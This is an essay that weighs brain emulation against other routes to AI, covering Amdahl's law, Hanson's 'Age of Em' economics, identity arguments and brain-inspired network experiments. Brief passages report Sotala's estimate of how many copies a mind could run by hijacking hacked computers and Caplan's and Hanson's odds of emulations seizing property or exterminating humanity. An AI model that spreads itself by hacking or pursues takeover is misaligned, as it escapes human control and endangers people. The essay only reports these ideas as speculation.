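A mind that runs just 10% faster than an otherwise equal rival gains more than a month of thinking time every year. Sotala also describes a "speed explosion", in which fast-thinking researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and design the next generation sooner. This could continue until physical constraints, such as the time it takes to build the machines, limited the pace. Emulated engineers could take part in a speed explosion without any change to their brains.

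Large groups can struggle to co-operate because one member's contribution to a common goal makes almost no difference, so each member is tempted to let the others do the work. Designers could in principle remove this temptation by building AI systems with no self-interest, but Sotala notes that emulated people might co-operate no better than living people do. In that case copying could even hurt them, because many identical workers would drive down their own wages and might not manage to pool their earnings.

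If AI systems store their skills in a common format, what one of them learns can also be copied to the rest. Bostrom thought the first emulations could not share skills this way, because brains have no such format. For example, a hospital that wanted a surgeon with a lawyer's training would have to send a copy of its emulated surgeon to law school.

The missing modules may be the most serious gap. People see easily but do geometry with effort because a large part of the brain specialises in vision. It recognises a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light. Sotala takes up Yudkowsky's suggestion that a digital mind might have a "codic cortex", which would perceive two differently written programs as the same procedure, much as people perceive the same blue. An emulated programmer has to read code with brain regions that evolved for other purposes. Giving her a codic cortex would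 require designing a new region and connecting it to the old ones.

One of the handicaps, a tendency to imagine any mind as roughly human, is also useful. People do this even with God or a computer, and even when told not to. It misleads them about machines but helps them understand other people. Sotala wrote that an AGI might start without any efficient model of human behaviour. In 2012 that looked like a point in favour of emulation, though language models have since learnt a good deal about human behaviour from human writing.

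### Any algorithm that works

Sotala points out that AGI designers can use any algorithm that works, whether or not it is biologically plausible. Someone building an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own algorithms, because a model that gets the same results another way is only a simulation. Evolution adapted those algorithms to the limits of biology, and they may run very inefficiently on a computer.

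A processor multiplies two nine-digit numbers in about a nanosecond. A person with pencil and paper might need five minutes, and so would her emulation. At 10^18 operations per second, the lowest of the roadmap's three likely levels, the computer running her would perform 3 × 10^20 operations for that one multiplication. She would use a calculator, but that helps only with the parts of thinking that somebody has already turned into a program.

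For the computing power that minds in general need, Sotala collected estimates of 10^14 and 10^11 operations per second, and one claim that an ordinary computer of 2007 would be enough. Some of these figures depend on a rough conversion between units, so only the size of the gap is informative. He also calculated how many copies of itself a mind could run by hacking other computers. If it needed 10^13 operations per second and took over as many computers as the most successful malware of the day, each a hundred times as powerful as a PC of that time, it could run 12,000 copies. The same hacked computers would run a single emulated person at about an eighth of normal speed.

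Freedom to change the algorithm also matters for later progress. Sotala cites a report by the US president's science advisers on a standard production-planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. An emulation would benefit fully from the hardware. It would benefit from better algorithms only where they computed the same brain more cheaply. (Planning a factory's output is a well-defined problem, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio for thought.)

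In 2012, though, freedom from biological constraints was less useful than it sounds, because the brain's algorithm was the only one known to do the full range of human work, and some of the brain's limits may help it learn.

### What a thousand processors buy

A buyer might hope to make up for an inefficient mind with more hardware. But by 2012 computers were gaining power mostly by doing more things at once, and Sotala warned that this might not make a mind much faster. He used Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a programmer can divide a fraction f of a job among n processors, and the rest has to run in sequence, then

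speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a job takes one processor 20 hours, and one of those hours has to run in sequence, so that f = 0.95. A thousand processors finish the other 19 hours of work in 68 seconds, but the sequential part still takes an hour, so the whole job runs about 19.6 times faster. Ten processors would give a speedup of 6.9, a hundred would give 16.8, and no number of processors can give more than 20.

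Nobody knows the right value of f for an emulated brain, and it may be much higher than 0.95. Neurons work in parallel, so a computer could in principle update all of them at once. For this reason, Bostrom thought emulations could probably gain speed from extra processors. But each round of updates needs the results of the previous one, so the rounds have to run in sequence.

Signals take roughly a millisecond to pass between neighbouring neurons, so processors that model neighbours have to exchange results about once per simulated millisecond. At ten thousand times human speed, they would have 100 nanoseconds for each exchange, in which light travels 30 metres. At a million times human speed, they would have one nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. Signals between distant parts of the brain take longer, so the processors that model those parts could be farther apart, but an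 operator could not keep speeding up a mind by adding more buildings full of computers.

Bostrom had such speeds in mind when he called a fast emulation the simplest example of superintelligence through speed. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he imagines an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed and writing a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Amdahl's law does not rule this out, but to reach even the lower speed by adding processors, engineers would have to reduce the sequential part to less than one ten-thousandth of the computation.

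The same arithmetic applies to a team. If a twentieth of the hedge fund's project must be done in order because each decision depends on the last, a thousand copies of the analyst will finish it at most 20 times faster than she would alone. The computer scientist John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems instead. In 20 hours, a thousand processors could do one hour of sequential work and 19,000 processor-hours of the rest, about 950 times what a single processor could do in that time. The fund might therefore research a thousand companies in the time it used to spend on one, though it could not get a report on any one company a thousand times faster.

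A single emulated mind could not easily use extra processors even to take on larger problems. Sotala suggests that a digital mind with more parallel power might follow more trains of thought at once, and he notes that brain size correlates with intelligence, both among humans and across species. An AI developer can train a larger network, but an emulated person has as many neurons as the original had, so any processors beyond those needed to run her brain at full speed would go unused.

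AI developers can also change a design to suit the hardware. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, caught on partly because it can process all the words of a training text at once, while earlier networks had to process them one by one. A similar change to an emulation would mean it no longer emulated the brain.

### Emulate first, improve later

Defenders of emulation can accept nearly all of this and reply that the copy is only a starting point. Engineers would first get a human mind working, then remove its limits one by one. The reasons for starting from a human are that a person's brain already works, although nobody fully understands how, and that it comes with that person's knowledge and character. Whether the plan is a good one depends on how much each change undermines those reasons.

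Restarting a worker from a rested snapshot does not alter her brain. For jobs that take longer than she can stay fresh, Shulman suggests letting a copy study the task, saving a new snapshot of that copy, and giving short subtasks to copies of the new snapshot. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that relying on brief copies of one central person could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learnt. The copy who is best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

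Shulman would also use copies to improve education. Experimenters could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, test them all, and use the best performers as templates for the next generation. This keeps the engineering advantage of a copy because the brain would still learn in the ordinary human way. But after fifty rounds of selection for test results, the winner might have little in common with the person who volunteered for the scan, apart from the same basic brain structure.

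Imitating a drug is difficult because the emulation may not include what the drug acts on. Stimulants change how neurons release and reabsorb certain chemicals, and a spiking neural network leaves those processes out. Engineers would have to work out how the drug affects neural firing and synapses throughout the brain, then write those effects in. That requires some of the understanding that emulation was supposed to make unnecessary. They could instead model the chemistry, but that would take far more computation.

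Shulman's list also includes the effects of surgery and genetic changes. Genetic changes are difficult because many genes have much of their effect while the brain is growing, and an emulation starts from a brain that has already grown.

Programmers could alter an emulated brain well beyond what surgeons do to patients. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that they could add neurons to part of the cortex, or make the existing ones more excitable, and see how performance changes. He expected such improvements to be fairly easy at first. Scanning might be the main obstacle to a first emulation, while improving it afterwards is a software problem, at least until the easiest gains run out. But no living person has had the enlarged region, so the original brain is much weaker evidence that the altered one will work. Bostrom says that a more fundamental reorganisation would move from emulation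 into AI.

Changes to motivation may have hidden drawbacks as well. Shulman was interested in groups of copies so loyal that each would sacrifice itself for the rest. *Shulman On Superorgs* argues that genetic and cultural evolution have long been adapting people to loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Other apparent defects of the mind may be similar compromises.

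Testing on copies would catch some of these problems much better than others. If an edit drives one copy in a thousand insane, a trial with 3,000 copies has a 95% chance of producing at least one case. If the harm takes twenty years to appear, the copies have to run for twenty subjective years, however many there are. Running them a hundred times faster would shorten the wait to about ten weeks, but a trial with 3,000 copies would still use up 60,000 subjective years of people's lives.

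Developers might not wait that long. Shulman expected that in a fully competitive market, even a small productivity gain could let one line of emulations outbid the others for computing power. Competition could then force everyone to adopt changes that raised output, even at some risk of insanity or altered values.

Bostrom proposed a more cautious procedure, in which a small group of copies receives each enhancement first and a panel of unenhanced copies examines them before anyone else gets it. He admitted that the panel could check its tests only on minds of existing ability but would have to use them on more capable ones. He called the general method augmentation. As *Superintelligence 14* summarises it, the builders start with a mind that has good motives and make it smarter, instead of designing good motives from scratch.

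Some of the gains do not require such edits. *Superintelligence 5*, the guide's chapter on forms of superintelligence, lists three that Bostrom distinguished. One does what a human does but faster, one consists of many smaller minds working together, and one can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Faster hardware and more copies might be enough for the first two, but an emulation would probably need a different brain for the third. Bostrom also thought any of the three could eventually develop the others, so emulated researchers might build a new kind of AI instead of editing their own brains, as Shulman had suspected.

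Bostrom expected people to abandon emulation even before that. He wrote in *The Conversation* that the technology would probably produce a "distorted human-ish mind" before it could copy anyone faithfully. Even earlier, the research would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI, as programmers borrowed whatever principles neuroscientists had found. An investor who only wanted intelligence would then have little reason to pay for a complete copy. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum later argued in *Everything and More* that emulation is at best no more compelling than the other far-flung routes to superintelligence.

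Someone who wants to live on as software cannot switch routes so easily. Chalmers thinks people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. They might replace the brain part by part, or scan it, load the result into a computer and then enhance it. Anyone who also wanted to remain the same person would have to make these changes slowly and accept many human limits for a long time.

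## 2016 to 2021: emulated people as workers and as ends in themselves

An emulated worker could keep every human limit and still be worth creating, because an employer could copy her as soon as she finished training. In 1994, Hanson worked out how such copying would affect wages, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he described a whole society based on it.

### The price of a copied lawyer

His 1994 example is an uploaded contract lawyer who does not mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy will start from scratch. The lawyer agrees if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether it can earn some minimum income. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its computer and body and repay the loan from its wages.

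As long as pay stays above the minimum, the lawyer has reason to agree to another copy. Each copy adds to the competition, so pay falls towards the lowest wage that any such upload will accept. A few willing uploads are enough to cause this, provided they cannot conspire to keep wages high. A large share of contract lawyers might then be copies of the same woman. If no upload knew a trade, investors could pay for one to learn it and recover the money from her copies, much as software companies recover the cost of writing a program. Hanson thought a family of copies might do badly at creative work because they all think alike.

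In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities, once about 1,000 people have been scanned and developers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Skill would no longer earn much extra, since the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as anyone else. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib when the book came out, he concludes that emulated people would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, because lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

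Living people would lose most of their ability to earn wages, but they would start out owning the land and the companies. Hanson thought those with diversified investments could stop working and keep getting richer.

Human limits make little difference in this economy because all the serious competitors have them. For example, boredom puts an emulated lawyer at little disadvantage because competing lawyers get bored too.

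### A cheaper lawyer

In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview about the book, Hanson said he was describing a world in which emulation is "the first kind of cheap human level AI". He assumes that when emulations arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability.

Some invented prices show how much depends on this. Suppose a living contract lawyer charges $60 an hour. An emulated lawyer's computer rents for $5 an hour, and she wants at least $1 on top. Copies multiply until the going rate falls to $6. Now suppose somebody builds a program from scratch that does the same work. If it costs $10 an hour to run, clients keep hiring copies. If it costs $1, competition pushes the rate towards $1. At that rate, the emulated lawyer would lose $4 an hour even if she asked for nothing beyond her computer's rent, so no investor would lend her the money to run.

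The program might be worse at the job. Let c_E be the hourly cost of running the emulation, c_A the hourly cost of running the program, and q the share of the emulation's work that the program gets through in an hour. An employer who cares only about cost chooses the emulation when

c_E < c_A / q

With q at one quarter, the program costs $4 for each hour of the lawyer's work, which is still less than she costs. Cheaper computers would not make her competitive, because they would cut both costs by the same proportion. She would have to use less computing relative to the program, which is hard because her computer also has to run the parts of her brain that move her legs.

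A living lawyer may still find work even if the program beats her at everything, because computers are scarce and her brain does not occupy one. The emulated lawyer runs on a computer, so her employer could switch her off and use the same machine to run five copies of the program.

Falling wages do not depend on emulation either. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about AI in general, using a standard formula for economic output:

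Y = A L^a K^b

Here L is labour, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more unit of labour would add, which is aAL^(a−1)K^b. If a is 0.6 and software multiplies the supply of labour a thousandfold while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls by a factor of about 16. Investment and better technology would soften the fall, and Epoch AI calls its argument plausible but not airtight. The extra labour could come from any software that can replace a worker. Much of Hanson's economics could therefore hold even if the new workers are not emulated people, and the emulated lawyer could be among those priced out.

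### What kind of person would employers copy?

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, granted Hanson's assumptions about the technology but criticized his social science. He posted ten criticisms on Econlib in June 2016, about half of which concern Hanson's choice of words or emphasis.

Caplan's most important objection for emulation concerns who gets copied. Hanson reasons that emulations will behave as people usually do because they are copies of people, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample. Caplan asked why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If he is right, employers would go to great trouble to copy human minds while selecting against most of what makes them human.

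*Caplan on Age of Em*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, replies that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with ourselves. Hanson adds that the best guide to emulated workers is the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not especially docile.

Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged them 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson excluded four of Caplan's verdicts that he thought did not count and recalculated the result as 12 wrong out of 19, or 63%. Half of those 12 verdicts came from Caplan's assumption that emulated workers would be like robots, so the audit mostly reflected their existing disagreement.

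Hanson's position is stronger as long as the work needs initiative and argument. But the jobs that best suit docile, standardised workers are also the ones in which a program built from scratch would most easily replace them.

Caplan also asked why employers would not threaten emulated workers with pain. Hanson replied that, according to research on motivation, such threats are useful only for routine physical labour. Caplan objected in a rejoinder that this research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. In July he added on his blog, Bet On It, that copying would remove a practical obstacle to slavery, which is that owners do not know how much a slave could do. An employer could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved, and punish every later copy who fell short.

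For Hanson, the central question was whether slavery is profitable. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he repeated that it has been rare in history and is not especially productive today. He also argued that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. But that expectation protects a volunteer only if someone enforces her terms after she is dead. Hanson had warned in 1994 that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves. He had also suggested that many of the first uploads might be people frozen after death, who could hardly negotiate. Caplan's evidence is also thin, resting largely on one weapons programme whose scientists had other reasons to work hard.

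Hanson and Caplan disagreed most about growth. Hanson expected the economy to double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold in a year. His reasons were that factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, and that farming and industry had each brought a huge jump in the growth rate. Caplan said he would be amazed if emulation even doubled the annual growth rate, given obstacles such as zoning laws and scarce natural resources. Hanson answered that people could have said the same before the Industrial Revolution. Caplan's best point is that faster growth runs into new obstacles faster, so removing today's obstacles would not be enough. The same disagreement applies to any other software that can do a person's job.

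Caplan's last criticism was about how living people would fare. If each generation of emulated people had a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, and about a hundred generations passed in a year, the chance over that year would be around 40%. After debating Hanson in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson had put the chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year at 30%. Hanson commented under the post that he had meant at most 30%.

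### Advanced AI first, emulation afterwards

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reversed Hanson's order of events in 2021. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he wrote about "digital people", mostly meaning simulations of particular humans. He drew heavily on *The Age of Em*, though he found the book overly specific in many places.

Hanson had expected neuroscientists to copy the brain before programmers could build a mind. Karnofsky thought neuroscientists were nowhere near copying one and saw no good way to forecast when they would. But in the FAQ on Cold Takes, he wrote that digital people might still arrive within a few decades, because advanced AI could speed up science dramatically. On this view, AI makes emulation possible, and emulation isn't needed to build AI.

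Karnofsky calls digital immortality "small potatoes" compared with the other effects he expects. He puts productivity first, for much the same reasons as Hanson. He also hopes for better social science. For example, a digital person could find out whether meditation is good for her by running a sped-up copy of herself that meditates for several years. A government of digital people might last indefinitely, for good or ill, if it could reset its citizens and their surroundings whenever something was about to change.

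In *Digital people* (2022), a post on his blog Experience Machines, the philosopher Robert Long asks why anyone would simulate people once AI is good enough to invent the tools for doing it. An AI that can transform neuroscience can presumably do ordinary jobs too. He expects digital people to be uncompetitive at most economically valuable tasks, especially if a faithful simulation has to include a lot of biology.

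Long described this part of his post as free-form speculation, but it follows from the lawyer example. In Karnofsky's scenario, the cheaper program already exists when the first emulated lawyer starts work, which removes most of the productivity argument for emulation. The argument for experiments on copies is less affected, because a study of how people respond to meditation needs subjects with human minds. The argument for immortality, the use Karnofsky thought least important, is also less affected.

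### Surviving as oneself

Someone who hopes to outlive her body wants something that remembers her childhood and laughs at the same jokes. A machine that is merely cleverer than she is would no more help her survive than a cleverer neighbour would. She might be glad to lose her tiredness, but that change would have to be made to an accurate copy of her.

A copy is no use to her unless it is conscious. Chalmers defends this possibility by imagining that surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time until no biological ones are left. Each replacement is a device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so the rest of the brain receives the same signals and the patient behaves as before.

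If the patient is no longer conscious at the end, her consciousness must have vanished suddenly or faded gradually. A sudden loss would mean that one neuron, or a tiny part of one, made the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely describing the colours of a sunset. She would be badly wrong about her own experience, although her reasoning still worked. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that she stays conscious throughout. He thinks consciousness is more like computing, which a simulated computer really does, than like the wetness of a rainstorm, which a simulated rainstorm lacks.

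Karnofsky uses the same argument. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists gradual replacement as one reason to think software could be conscious. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that experience may require a biological substrate.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith rejects the first step. As Long explains, he denies that surgeons could carry out the replacement without changing how the patient behaves. Neurons pass on pulses, but they also take part in the diffusion of small molecules through the brain. Blood flow affects them, and events inside the cell alter which genes are active. A device that copied only the pulses would leave all this out, so the patient would act less like herself with each replacement. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a non-biological part might count if it did all the same things, but he thinks the usual candidates would not do them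 all.

Long replies that a computer could simulate the molecules and the blood flow too. This may save emulation but not the replacement argument, because a simulated molecule cannot drift into a neighbouring real neuron, which leaves no gradual path from the brain to the computer. Long then turns to another of Karnofsky's arguments. A perfect copy of Karnofsky would reason as he does from the same facts and conclude that it was conscious, so he could hardly call its reasoning mistaken while trusting his own. Long thinks this argument succeeds, but it is weaker than the replacement argument because a sceptic can say that Karnofsky's experience is evidence the copy might lack.

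How seriously the brain's biology threatens the prospect of emulation depends on why that biology matters. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) distinguishes several versions of the objection that neurons do more than fire. If consciousness depends on the chemistry itself, no emulation on an ordinary computer will be conscious. The brain's full activity might also be too complex for any digital computer to reproduce in a practical amount of time. Or the biology may only restrict which algorithms would work, in which case engineers need a more detailed model. In that case, a person hoping to survive as an emulation should want it to include more of the brain's biology, the opposite of what Tyler recommended for an intelligent machine.

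The copy also has to be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a man's brain every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any single month's replacement kills him, and if none does, he is still there at the end. Chalmers is reasonably confident that someone could survive this. He then imagines doing it in hours, then in seconds, and finds no obvious point at which the process would become fatal.

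But current scanning methods slice up a dead brain, and Chalmers says he would hesitate before a procedure that replaced his brain all at once. The best argument that a person would survive uploading applies to gradual replacement, which nobody knows how to do.

### What people who preserve brains think

The answer already has practical importance for some people interested in biostasis, which means preserving people after death, by cooling or chemical fixation, in the hope of reviving them later. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 people who work in the field to answer a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. The researchers asked respondents, among other things, whether an emulation, done as well as possible, would count as revival for them.

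| Would emulation be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 | 18% |

So 73% at least leaned towards yes and 23% towards no. With 22 respondents, one person changing sides would move each figure by almost five points. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves were told to answer as someone they knew might, and people who work in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a survey in which about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. Philosophers are slightly more likely to say no in a related case, a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and rebuilds him from new matter. In a survey published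 in 2023, 40% called this death and 35% survival.

Asking the first emulated person would not settle the question because, as one respondent pointed out, a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about emulation would be enthusiastic too.

The practitioners gave emulation an average 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. Neuroscientists in a separate survey, described in Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, gave a median of around 40% to a similar question about emulating a brain from preserved tissue. For someone who wants to survive, the alternatives to emulation are other methods of revival rather than better language models. The practitioners gave 53% to rebuilding the body with molecular nanotechnology and 23% to repairing its cells in place.

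The objection that a copied brain is a handicapped machine therefore defeats only one of the three aims, getting intelligence. It does not affect the aim of survival, which depends on consciousness and identity. For someone who wants a mind with human values, the limits are a drawback that might be worth accepting if emulated people were safer than other AI.

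## 2017 to 2025: whether biological constraints help or only hinder

Tyler treated the brain's limits as faults in a component, and Sotala mostly listed them as handicaps that a machine could escape. Griffiths suggested that some of these limits help people learn so quickly. If he is right, an AI without them might lack an advantage that people have. Researchers can test this by building a limit into an artificial network and seeing whether it improves.

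### Making long connections expensive

A brain has to supply every connection with energy and fit it inside a skull, and long connections need the most energy and space. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on how these demands affect a network. According to the University of Cambridge, they gave each unit of a small artificial network a position in a virtual space and made it harder for distant units to connect.

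The task was a simplified version of the maze problems given to rats and macaques. A follow-up from the same group, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024), gives the details. A goal appears in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid for 20 time steps, then disappears for 10. Two options then appear for another 20, and the network has to pick the one closer to where the goal was. Guessing is correct 25% of the time.

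In the follow-up, each network had 100 units in a box measuring 5 × 5 × 4. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to make this total as small as possible:

L = L_task + γ L_constraint

L_task measures the network's mistakes, and γ sets how much the constraint counts. For the comparison networks, L_constraint was the sum of the connection strengths, Σ|w_ij|, which favours few and weak connections wherever they are. For the spatial networks it was Σ|w_ij| d_ij c_ij, where d_ij is the distance between units i and j, and c_ij measures how easily signals pass between them through the network as a whole. A connection between opposite corners of the box is about 6.4 times as long as one between neighbours, so at equal strength and c it adds about 6.4 times as much to L_constraint.

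The spatial networks developed several features of real brains that nobody had programmed in. They formed hubs, units with many connections that relay signals for the rest, and divided into clusters more sharply than the comparison networks did. Single units also responded to a mixture of things, such as several locations in the maze, as many neurons do.

The constraint did not make the networks better at the task. Sheeran and colleagues analysed networks with and without it that could exceed 90% accuracy, so it changed how the networks were organised much more than what they could do. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) tested a similar penalty on a foraging task and had the same outcome. It varied the size of the network and the strength of the penalty, and every network reached high accuracy.

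This is a good result for neuroscientists because it suggests why brains are built as they are. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* found that networks of this type could predict activity in human brain scans, but only if their units had the same spatial arrangement as the real brain regions.

The benefit to an engineer would be shorter wiring. Akarca told the university that the wiring cost was much lower than in a typical AI system, and argues in the essay *AI needs the constraints of the human brain* that evolution finds efficient solutions because survival depends on using energy well. But the distances in the experiment were virtual, so keeping two units close together saves little on an ordinary chip unless the hardware has the same layout. Robots have to process a constant stream of information on a limited supply of power,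 so Achterberg expects their brains to look more like ours than the systems in large computing clusters do.

One later experiment did report higher accuracy. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) used recordings and electron-microscope images of nearly 12,000 neurons from a mouse's visual cortex. They positioned their networks' units to match the mouse's neurons and based the starting weights on how closely the neurons' activity was correlated. They then trained eleven variants on three small decision tasks, including the one with the goal and the grid. A variant with all the mouse-derived features averaged 92%, 87% and 95% accuracy on the three tasks, while several variants that lacked some or all of those features stayed near chance on the second and third. The starting weights helped most. But small networks can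 usually learn tasks this simple without mouse data, so the comparison networks may have been unusually weak.

### How much data people and models need

The best reason to think AI lacks something useful is how much text it needs. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, with a rough upper bound of 30 to 40 million by age three. Even open-source language models routinely train on trillions of words. At a million words a month, a child would need about 83,000 years to hear one trillion.

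Estimates of how many words older people have encountered vary. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) suggests 100 million to a billion by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million for someone of college age. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares a 13-year-old's 100 million words with the training of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The model's score on a standard grammar test rose from chance to 74% over the equivalent of about 230 billion words, more than two thousand times the child's total.

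The comparison is not quite fair to the models. Children see and touch what people are talking about, and they can ask questions. A model also learns chemistry, case law and several programming languages, so much of its extra training text goes into knowledge that no child has.

Language models trained on the kind of language children hear still lag behind children. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months old. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but their grasp of meaning and world knowledge improved more slowly than in models trained on synthetic text. Frank finds that children learn words faster and faster as they hear more, while language models do not, even when trained on speech addressed to children. He thinks this growing efficiency may explain why children need so much less language than models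 do.

### What fits in a genome

One explanation is that children do not start from nothing. Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and owes little to clever learning algorithms. Animals are born with highly structured brain wiring, which lets them learn very rapidly.

The human genome, at about 750 megabytes, is far too small to list a brain's two petabytes of wiring. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a simpler animal's genome could list all of its wiring. A table of every possible connection among the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold up to 200 million.

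The human genome has to pass on rules for wiring instead. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a very short rule that specifies a grid of any size. Zador calls this compression a genomic bottleneck, and he and his colleagues suspect that it helps. A short rule has no room for accidental detail, so the rules that survive should be useful in many situations. The bottleneck also limits how much information evolution could have contributed. A trillion words of text take up several terabytes and the genome less than one gigabyte, so children, who learn without that much text, cannot be inheriting an equivalent amount of information.

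Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea with two artificial networks. A small "genomic" network receives the labels of two neurons in a larger network and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair wires up the whole of the larger network. The researchers looked for a genome G that minimises

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where E₀ is the larger network's error before it has had any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets the balance between the two. In practice they fixed the size and then went round a loop: train the large network a little, fit the small one to its weights, and rebuild the large one from the small.

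A genome of 1,973 numbers could generate a network of 636,010 numbers for recognising handwritten digits. With no training, that network was right 94% of the time, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. For colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, a genome 92 times smaller than its network gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training.

This is impressive as innate ability, but Zador also made an argument about learning quickly, and the results on that were mixed. On the photographs, networks with inherited wiring started ahead but then learnt at the same rate as networks with random initial weights. Wiring inherited from the digit task slightly slowed a network that had to learn to recognise clothes. The clearest success was with a simulated cheetah that had to run as fast as it could. Ordinary training often produced tricks such as gliding along upside down,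 while networks that had passed through the bottleneck ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the bottleneck networks adapted much faster because they had no tricks to unlearn. Shuvaev and colleagues did not try to compete with the best AI systems on any of these tasks.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, found a different advantage. One task was to determine whether the last n digits of a string of ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. If a network handles strings up to length N and has M units in each module, training its connections directly means adjusting a number of values proportional to NM². When a small network generated the connections between modules instead, the number of values to adjust hardly grew with N. The resulting networks also withstood random damage to those connections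 better when the modules were small.

In the test closest to current AI, Kotar and Tuckute (2025, *Model Connectomes*) trained a language model with 124 million weights on 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They removed the weakest fifth of its connections, reset the rest to a standard strength while keeping each one's sign, positive or negative, and trained it again. They repeated this until about a quarter of the connections were left. They then gave this wiring to a new model and trained it on only 100 million tokens, roughly what a child hears by the age of ten. It predicted text better than a full network that started with random weights, and much better than one with equally sparse random wiring. A larger version did about as well as a standard 124-million-weight model trained on all 4 billion tokens.

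However, the inherited wiring came from those 4 billion tokens, forty times as many as the child-sized set. A developer who has the larger set can train on it directly. The method would save data only if many later models reused the same wiring, as every child reuses wiring that evolution produced.

### What has improved AI so far

Several basic ideas in AI came from studying the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks to a 1943 model of nerve cells, and the networks that recognise images to experiments on the visual cortex of cats. But backpropagation, the method that calculates how to change each weight to reduce the network's error, did not come directly from neuroscience. Networks had about three layers in the 1990s. In the 2010s they grew to dozens and then hundreds of layers, after programmers found ways to run many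 of the calculations at once.

The transformer is less like the brain than the recurrent networks that came before it. About a decade ago, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, recurrent networks looked like the way forward for language. They have loops, as the brain does, and carry forward a summary of what they have read. The transformer has no such loops and no working memory of its own. Instead, it takes in the whole text again, including what it has just written, every time it adds a word. Its central operation, attention, multiplies two sets of activity, which would be awkward to do with neurons.

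The switch from recurrent networks to transformers comes close to a direct test of one human limit. A recurrent network has to compress the past into a memory of fixed size, as a person does, while a transformer can look back at every word in its input. Language models improved enormously after developers dropped the limit. Transformers use more energy, however, which is one reason some developers are looking at recurrent designs again. The essay in The Transmitter nevertheless predicts that AI and neuroscience will keep diverging, and does not treat this as a problem. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence".

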